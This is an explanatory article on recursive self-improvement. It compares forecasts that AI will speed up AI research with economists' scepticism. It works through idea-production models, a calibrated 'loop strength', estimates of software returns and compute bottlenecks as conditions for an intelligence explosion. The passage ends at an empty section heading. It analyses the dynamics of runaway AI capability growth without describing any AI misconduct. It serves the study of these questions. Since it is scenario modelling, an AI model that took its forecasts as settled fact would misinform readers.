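# Recursive self-improvement: judging forecasts that AI will speed up AI research, and why economists and AI developers disagree

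## What the forecast claims and how to state it

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which can then help make still more capable ones. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the leading AI developer Anthropic, estimated in issue 455 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that there is a 60 per cent or greater chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects far less. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by about 0.55 per cent and GDP by 1 to 1.5 per cent over the next decade.

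Taken literally, both forecasts could come true, because Clark's is about what a machine in a laboratory could do in 2028 and Acemoglu's is about what an economy will produce over ten years. But the two camps do disagree. In April 2026 Acemoglu told an audience in Toronto that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to the predictions of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). Identifying where they disagree requires separating the several things people mean by "recursive self-improvement".

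### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He gave a reason for thinking that the machine could improve on its own design, but he took for granted that each round of improvement would make the next one at least as fruitful. Much of the modern dispute is about that assumption.

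According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in writings of 2001 and 2008, and may well have coined it. He had in mind a "seed AI" that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms. In his own summary, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected capability to rise fast, over weeks or hours, and locally, with one system ending up far smarter than anything else around.

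The economist Robin Hanson objected to the word "local". He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008, and the exchange later became a book. Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually outdo people at almost every mental task. But he rejected the scenario that Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes from Hanson's later work: a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI system and leaves the rest of the world behind. Economies are full of tools that help people make better tools, and the gains have generally spread across many firms instead of putting one far ahead.

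Part of this objection is out of date, because Clark's forecast concerns companies that spend enormous sums on chips and staff, and "tiny" no longer describes the resources of a frontier project. These companies still face Hanson's underlying question of how far one laboratory can get ahead of an economy that supplies its chips, electricity and customers.

### Three meanings of one term

Economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, classified the current uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" in a short note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, apply the term to any process in which AI models help produce better models. Nathan Lambert, who writes on the training of language models, reserves it for feedback strong enough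 to produce growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously.

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, such as four months. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks, for example from four months to three and then to two.

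*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models must keep producing better models, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not cancel the gains. Lambert thinks that models will become central to AI development but that friction will prevent these conditions from being met, leaving progress closer to linear than exponential. His forecast therefore counts as recursive self-improvement under the loosest definition but not under his own.

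Whether recursive self-improvement is already happening also depends on the definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called that process recursive self-improvement. A month later, Favaro and Clark used the term in a different sense and wrote, "We are not there yet."

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work and define related terms instead. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. Research is *automatable* when AI can, unaided, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. A *self-sustaining acceleration* occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without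 any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. This can happen in an equation but not in a real machine, though the definition helps distinguish runaway growth from growth that is only fast. It is least confusing to use "recursive self-improvement" for the broad idea and these other terms for the stronger claims.

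### Four claims that forecasts run together

A forecast of explosive change usually contains four separate claims: that AI helps researchers, that AI research becomes fully automated, that the resulting acceleration sustains itself, and that the wider economy changes fast. People often use evidence for one of these claims to draw a conclusion about another.

AI can help a great deal without fully automating research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute,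 and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Research may go much faster and still need people as long as somebody has to decide what is worth working on and what counts as success.

Full automation also doesn't guarantee that the acceleration sustains itself, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find. In an invented example, AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of the software's efficiency makes the AI researchers 1.5 times as productive. The easy ideas go first, so each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 16 and the one after that about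 21, so progress slows down even though research is fully automated. If instead each doubling makes the researchers twice as productive and the next one takes only 1.5 times as much research, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7. The whole infinite series is then over after 48 months, which on paper is an intelligence explosion. We would need measurements to tell which case is closer to the truth.

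The claims also need not come true in order. A self-sustaining acceleration requires that progress speed up without *growth* in the human workforce, and a laboratory with a constant number of human researchers could meet that condition before it had automated all their work.

Finally, AI could speed up its own progress while the economy carried on much as before. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI systems might improve very fast at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check easily, and much more slowly at other work. Even broad capabilities face delays outside the laboratory. A system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but Favaro and Clark, who expect more from AI than most economists do, concede that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does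 over decades of use".

### How AI progress is made

"Progress" covers several inputs, and AI acts on some more directly than on others. The most visible is training compute, the computation a developer uses to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Algorithmic efficiency is the second large input. It measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so if last year's performance takes a third as much compute this year, efficiency has tripled. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about threefold, for the main stage of training alone, to tenfold for the whole process. The two inputs roughly multiply, so a developer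 with four times the compute and three times the efficiency has the equivalent of twelve times the compute. Researchers call this product effective compute. It is only an approximation because recent algorithmic gains have been larger for big training runs than for small ones. Some better algorithms may therefore help little until a developer has the chips to use them at scale.

Data matters too, both the text models first train on and the tasks developers build for later training. Some researchers think better data accounts for most of what is usually counted as algorithmic progress.

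Better algorithms come mostly from trial and error. In Clark's account, developers scale up part of a working system, fix what breaks and scale again, and ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive only every few years. These experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. More recently, developers have also begun using inference compute, the computation needed to run trained models, for AI research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

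In the research feedback loop, a more capable model does more or better research, the research yields more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute. In a second, slower loop, capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Forecasters who mention "the loop" do not always say which one they mean. The second would operate to some degree even if AI never did any research.

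### What the two common measures measure

AI capability has no natural unit, so forecasters use measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which lets Epoch compare models that have no test in common. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In the relationship they use, a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to a gain of about 15 points. A constant yearly rise in ECI therefore corresponds to steady *exponential* growth in effective compute, and only a yearly rise that gets larger over time would indicate acceleration.

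METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. According to Clark, the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of the 12-hour tasks, so the figure is no reason to trust it with a job of that length. Nor does it mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of spring 2026, at "at least" 16 hours. That is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so a forecast of a 200-hour horizon assumes a test that METR has not yet built.

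Both numbers come from tasks that somebody knows how to score, and neither measures how fast research goes. Salvaggio objects that using such tasks restricts assessment to the kinds of problem that fit on a test. The scores still have meaning, but a forecaster who infers from a rising score that research is speeding up needs to justify that inference.

### What a forecast has to state

A forecast can be judged right or wrong later only if it specifies a quantity, a baseline period, a date, a probability and the conditions under which it applies. The baseline is the easiest to forget. Suppose someone predicts that AI will soon improve "twice as fast". Anthropic reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months in earlier years and about every four months more recently. The prediction means doubling every two months if the baseline is the recent trend, but only every three and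 a half months if it is the earlier one, and that has nearly happened already.

Conditions matter because a forecast about the economy usually depends on an unstated forecast about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates the two in its survey of 69 economists. They forecast annual US GDP growth of 2.5 per cent based on their own expectations of AI, and 3.5 per cent by 2050 in a scenario of very rapid AI progress, which they gave a 14 per cent chance. With separate figures, a reader in 2050 can tell whether the economists misjudged AI progress or its effect on growth.

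Clark's forecast already has a date and a probability, and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds an earlier checkpoint of 30 per cent by 2027. The quantity is the weak part. Speaking to Axios, Clark described a system that one could tell to "Make a better version of yourself" and that would then do it alone. He did not say how much better. The size of the model matters as well, because Clark himself expects that a demonstration with a small model will come sooner than one at the frontier. And in his newsletter he wrote of a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, whereas Axios reported a 60 per cent chance of a model actually training one. In January 2029 Clark and a sceptic could look at the same laboratory and both claim to have been right. A version that prevents this might read:

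> By 31 December 2028, at least one developer will have instructed an AI system to build its successor, and the system will have done so with no human labour on the ideas, code, experiments or training. The successor will beat the highest earlier ECI score by at least as much as the top score rose in an average six months of 2024 and 2025. The probability that all of this happens is 60 per cent. The forecast lapses if a law or an agreement halts frontier training before that date, or if the developers' supply of chips stops growing.

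The thresholds are only illustrations, and Clark has not committed himself to any of them. If he adopted them, he would have to reconsider the 60 per cent. Requiring that AI has done something, rather than that it plausibly could, lowers the probability. The exemptions for a halt or a chip shortage raise it.

Even in this form, the forecast covers only the full automation of AI research. To predict a self-sustaining acceleration, Clark would need to name a growth rate that rises while staff and chips stay constant. He would need figures for productivity and GDP, like Acemoglu's, to predict an economic transformation. Those figures depend on Acemoglu's estimate, as reported by Lichtenberg, that firms will profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term. A system that could carry out AI research unaided would cast doubt on that estimate only to the extent that firms could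 profitably use it for other work.

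## Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

An acceleration sustains itself only if better AI adds research faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. Economists compare these two effects using a model of innovation that is about thirty years old.

### Why the next idea costs more

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. The progress a field makes in a year depends on how much research labour it employs and on what it has already discovered. In AI, the sum of past discoveries is the level of algorithmic efficiency. Economists often write the relationship as

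> yearly gain in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress in a year. If it is lower, they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of new progress to past progress: when efficiency is 1 per cent higher, the same team's yearly gain is (1 − β) per cent higher. Past discoveries could push this number up or down, because they give researchers better tools but also use up the easy ideas.

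Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and a fixed team adds 10 to it in a year, for growth of 10 per cent. Later, efficiency reaches 200. With an elasticity of 1, the same team now adds 20 a year, so growth is still 10 per cent and efficiency rises exponentially. With an elasticity of 0.5, the team adds only 14, so growth has fallen to 7 per cent and will keep slowing. With an elasticity of 1.5, the team adds 28, so growth has risen to 14 per cent and progress is accelerating. This acceleration is self-sustaining because it requires no additional researchers. A fixed team produces exponential growth only if the elasticity is exactly 1.

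In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated the real value and found it was well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth had required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms reach the same result when they exclude AI's own contribution. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post that surveys the debate, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since fitted a model to AI research and concluded that its ideas are probably getting harder to find too. On this evidence, a fixed team of human researchers could not even keep AI progress at a constant rate.

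### What AI adds to the model

Even as ideas get harder to find, the feedback loop could sustain itself, because AI systems can join the workforce that does AI research. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, built one of the first formal models of the loop inside AI development. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median forecast was 2.9 years from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The loop in Davidson's model could either keep accelerating or die down, depending on its inputs.

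Cunningham and colleagues add the same idea to the Jones model in two steps. First, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the AI is. Capability and human labour then combine to produce further gains in efficiency. They calculate the strength of this path by multiplying the elasticities along it. In a hypothetical case where 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability raises the yearly gain in efficiency by 0.8 per cent, the path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

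AI's contribution of 0.4 adds to the direct effect of past progress on new progress. If the direct elasticity is 0.5, the total is 0.9, just short of the 1 needed for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI would have to supply the full difference between 1 and the direct elasticity, here 0.5. The loop strength is AI's contribution divided by that difference, 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the loop strength is above 1, the total elasticity is too.

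Nobody can observe most of these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into things that somebody might measure. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort, and arrive at

> loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

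The return to research is the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency that a laboratory gets for each per cent of growth in research effort. It equals λ / β, the ratio of the two exponents in the Jones model, so it falls when researchers duplicate each other's work and when ideas get harder to find.

### The calibration

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume research effort also triples, because staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Compound growth has to be compared in logarithms, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

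They estimate how much capability rises with efficiency from the relationship between compute and the ECI, assuming that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does. The score rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, or about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase (a factor of *e*, the base of natural logarithms).

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much research effort increases with capability, so they calculated how large the increase would have to be for the feedback loop to sustain itself. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises capability by 6.5 ECI points. With a return to research of 1, those points have to produce a 2.7-fold increase in research effort, or the next gain will take longer than the last. That requires about 15 per cent more research effort per point (1 / 6.5, in natural logs). Anthropic would have met this condition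 if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, studies had not shown convincingly that AI made engineers any faster. By Opus 4.8, 16 points later, Anthropic staff reported in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or roughly 9 per cent per point. The loop strength is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI's effect on research per point would have to be about 1.8 times as strong.

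The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity had doubled over the first ten of the 16 points and again over the last six, the average would be the same, but the most recent response would be nearly 12 per cent per point and the loop strength would be 0.75. The most recent response matters more to a forecast than the average, but it is harder to measure.

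### How far to trust a loop strength of 0.6

In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. The first row of the table shows that calibration. The other rows apply the same formula but change one assumption at a time, to show how far the result moves. Some of the changed inputs come from Whitfill and Cunningham's survey of the evidence, and others are invented.

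| Assumption | Return to research | Extra research effort per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 2.1 | 9% | 1.2 |
| AI inference is 5% of research spending, and its recent growth counts in full | 0.7 | 9% | 0.4 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 1.0 | 4% | 0.3 |
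| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research costs | 1.0 | 3% | 0.2 |

The first change alone raises the loop above 1. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, while the tenfold figure covers the whole training process. Researchers outside the laboratories have poor information on how much compute developers have used since 2024, so they cannot easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more training compute.

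The estimate for research effort has a different problem. Staff and chips have both grown about threefold a year, so the way a laboratory divides its spending between them makes little difference to the estimate. But the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. Even if inference were only 5 per cent of research spending, this increase would raise the growth of total research effort by about half. The return to research would fall to 0.7, because the laboratory would be putting in much more effort for the same threefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues left inference out because nobody outside OpenAI knows its share of spending, and because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents were widely used. If the agents have sped up algorithmic progress since then, the estimates of progress and effort both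 need updating. The method also assumes steady growth, and a 100-fold jump in six months violates that assumption.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 figure better measured than the others, although it describes the effect of adding compute. It applies to algorithms only if they work equally well at every scale, but recent algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones.

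The 9 per cent is the weakest input. It relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures workers' productivity rather than total research effort, which depends on chips as well as people. An engineer who works four times as fast does not make experiments run four times as fast. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a one-third weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by about 60 per cent over the 16 points instead of 300 per cent, and the loop strength is only 0.2.

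The same formula gives values both above and below 1 when using inputs that informed people have defended. Most of the plausible corrections to the productivity figure lower the loop strength, so a value below 1 is the better guess for the period up to mid-2026. The evidence is too weak to exclude a value above 1, and Whitfill and Cunningham write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They would most like to see a randomised trial that measures how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A laboratory could give some teams the newest model and others its predecessor, then compare how much research each team produced.

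### A loop below 1 still speeds up progress

A feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 still matters. Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate how much it speeds up progress, but the answer follows from their equations in a few lines.

Suppose that growth in staff and chips would, without any help from AI, raise algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent a week. With a loop strength of 0.5, that 1 per cent makes AI more useful for research and leads to another 0.5 per cent. The 0.5 per cent leads to a further 0.25, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2, so efficiency eventually grows by 2 per cent a week. In general,

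> growth with the loop = growth without the loop / (1 − loop strength)

A loop strength of 0.2 multiplies long-run growth by 1.25, and the calibrated value of 0.56 multiplies it by 2.3. The multiple is 5 at a strength of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise double every eight months, a loop strength of 0.5 would shorten the doubling time to four months.

The formula assumes constant elasticities, steady growth in staff and chips, and enough time for effects to pass through the whole loop. It also leaves out growth in training compute. Developers keep training on more chips, which makes the AI systems doing research more capable even when the algorithms stay the same, and so adds to research effort in every cycle. Including this effect would raise the predicted growth.

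Below 1, though, the loop can only multiply growth that comes from outside it. If a laboratory stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would slow down at 0.5 or 0.9, but would still accelerate above 1. Developers are likely to keep buying chips over the next two or three years, so for a forecast of that period, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 may matter more than whether the loop eventually crosses 1.

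An observed acceleration doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rise in loop strength from zero to 0.5 would eventually double the rate of improvement. Faster growth in Anthropic's compute could also double it, even with no loop.

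### The argument that the loop will exceed 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength since coding agents appeared. Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens once AI does all research on AI software, with the stock of chips held constant. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is the most developed case that the loop's strength could then exceed 1.

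Their argument depends on a quantity they call *r*, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They define a doubling of software as any improvement that doubles the cognitive work AI can do on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, but the workforce is also twice as large, so the doublings arrive at a constant pace. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires, so the doublings come faster and faster.

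No fully automated laboratory exists yet, but *r* also describes research by people, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from history. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compared this progress with the number of researchers publishing in the field and estimated a median *r* of 1.4, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

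Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards, because the image-recognition figure measures only how efficiently developers can train a system to a fixed standard. They think counting improvements made after training, such as better prompting and better tools built around a model, might double *r*, and counting new abilities might double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4.

Eth and Davidson assume, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows. Even so, AI software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to a year of progress at the pace of early 2025, when chips also contributed. This improvement would start from systems that could already do everything an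 AI researcher does.

Their evidence for *r* above 1 is weaker than the range of 1 to 4 suggests. The interval for image recognition, the closest field with a proper estimate, includes values below 1, and the two adjustments that raise the range are guesses. The number of people who publish papers is a crude measure of research effort. All the historical progress also took place while researchers were getting more and faster chips. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that if the chips caused part of that progress, a laboratory with a fixed stock of them would have a lower *r*, possibly much lower. They answer that better algorithms make each experiment need less computing, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, judge that all the work on this question so far has used flawed data and models,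 and they attribute the wide disagreement among experts to those flaws.

Eth and Davidson's conclusion is compatible with a loop strength of 0.56 today. Their *r* is essentially what Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, but the two papers differ on the other two parts of the formula. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency currently leads to about 0.56 per cent more research effort. Eth and Davidson assume that it would lead to a full 1 per cent after full automation, because AI systems would then be the whole workforce. With a return to research of 1, full automation would bring the loop strength to exactly 1, the threshold at which the loop can sustain itself. Whether it did so would depend on whether the true return was, say, 0.7 or 1.4, and present data cannot distinguish between the two.

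### How long an acceleration could last

Even a loop that exceeds 1 may not stay there, because elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and show how this could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total cost can't fall by more than half unless AI starts to improve the other one too. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs on the chips reaches 50 per cent of its theoretical maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

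Eth and Davidson agree that *r* has to fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but they see no reason for that limit to be close to human ability. They point out that leading developers already train models with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

Another limit is the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because it requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the twentieth has to take about a day and a half. If every trip round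 the loop includes training a new model, then both the training and the experiments that come before it have to shrink from months to days to hours.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms shorten training too, which is true as long as developers don't use the gains to train larger models. Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time, so a loop could produce a long acceleration without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

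### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is much more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog *Noahpinion* in September 2026, he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56. Naam still expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, and to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, but he thinks a runaway would take a major conceptual breakthrough.

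Most of the difference between 0.56 and Naam's range depends on how much of the research process AI affects. The figure of 9 per cent per ECI point is calculated as if a fourfold gain in staff productivity were a fourfold gain in all research effort. If the gain applies only to labour, and labour is a third of the cost, the loop has to become about five times stronger to sustain itself. If the gain is also twofold instead of fourfold, the required increase is about ten- or elevenfold. These two corrections reproduce Naam's range, though he may have calculated it differently.

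Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, which they could not carry out for lack of data. A laboratory can get more work out of AI by running either more copies or better ones, and the available estimates imply that one extra ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. If that share were 10 per cent, an ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The loop strength would then be between 0.1 and 0.2, and the gap would again be five- to tenfold.

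By this method, the gap could close as AI takes over a larger share of the research budget, which strengthens the loop even if the models become no more useful per point. At a share of 50 per cent, the same figures give a loop strength between 0.5 and 1. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the share is rising quickly, though from an unknown and probably very low level. So even if Naam's factor of five to ten is right, it describes how laboratories currently do research and could be out of date within a year or two.

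Naam would answer that spending more on AI researchers will not buy much more research. He cites OpenAI's own data, which show that tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is a useful warning against treating activity as output. But the data don't show how much research improved, because a team may use AI to choose better experiments instead of running more of them, and a limited supply of chips would restrict the number of experiments in any case.

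In his follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam criticises what others assume about adding researchers. In Eth and Davidson's simple illustration, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour multiplies the rate of improvement by about 2.6. Naam finds much weaker effects in experiments with large teams of AI agents. Such teams finish many separate tasks faster, but their ability to solve harder problems rises slowly and sometimes stops rising. In the terms of the Jones model, he doubts that λ is anywhere near 1 for copies of the same AI. Doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, and 32 times as many if it is 0.2.

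An experiment that METR published in July 2026 supports him. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training time people compete to reduce. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to have run out of easy improvements. The agents' results come from a single run on one small and heavily optimised model, so they are weak evidence about research at the frontier.

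A stronger reply to Naam is that his evidence concerns more copies of the same AI, while the feedback loop also produces better AIs. A more capable model may find improvements that a thousand copies of its predecessor would miss. But Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much research effort a more capable model adds.

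## Bottlenecks inside AI laboratories

How much a more capable model adds to research depends on what else the research needs. If AI systems write code a hundred times as fast as people but every idea then waits a week for chips to test it, progress will not be a hundred times as fast. Economists have studied the supply of chips for experiments more than any other bottleneck. A laboratory could also run short of data, time to train new models, or people with good judgement about what to try. Some better algorithms may also work only in very large models.

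### How far labour can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. For AI research, with K for experimental compute and L for research labour (human and AI together), it is

> research effort = (a × K^s + (1 − a) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

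With equal weights and K and L both at 1, research effort is also 1. Suppose the laboratory then gets ten times as much AI labour but no more chips. If σ is 0.5, then s is −1 and effort rises to 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1.8. Adding more labour shrinks only the 0.5/10, so effort can never exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2. The same tenfold increase in labour raises effort to 3.2 if σ is 1 and to 4.3 if σ is 2.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Upper limit |
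|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is above 1, enough careful thought can make up for experiments that a laboratory lacks the chips to run. If it is below 1, the number of chips eventually limits the pace of research, because more thought cannot fully replace experiments.

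The ceiling also depends on the weights. When σ is 0.5, the ceiling equals 1 divided by the weight on compute. If the weights follow spending, and staff account for about a third of the cost of developing a model, compute has a weight of two-thirds and the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze the feedback loop when AI can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips is fixed. With σ below 1, growth can become explosive only if a fixed team of humans could have made it explosive without AI. They find this implausible, and the evidence that ideas get harder to find supports their view. But a ceiling of 32 still allows progress to become many times faster before it levels off, so the size of σ matters even when it is below 1.

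### What the laboratories' spending shows

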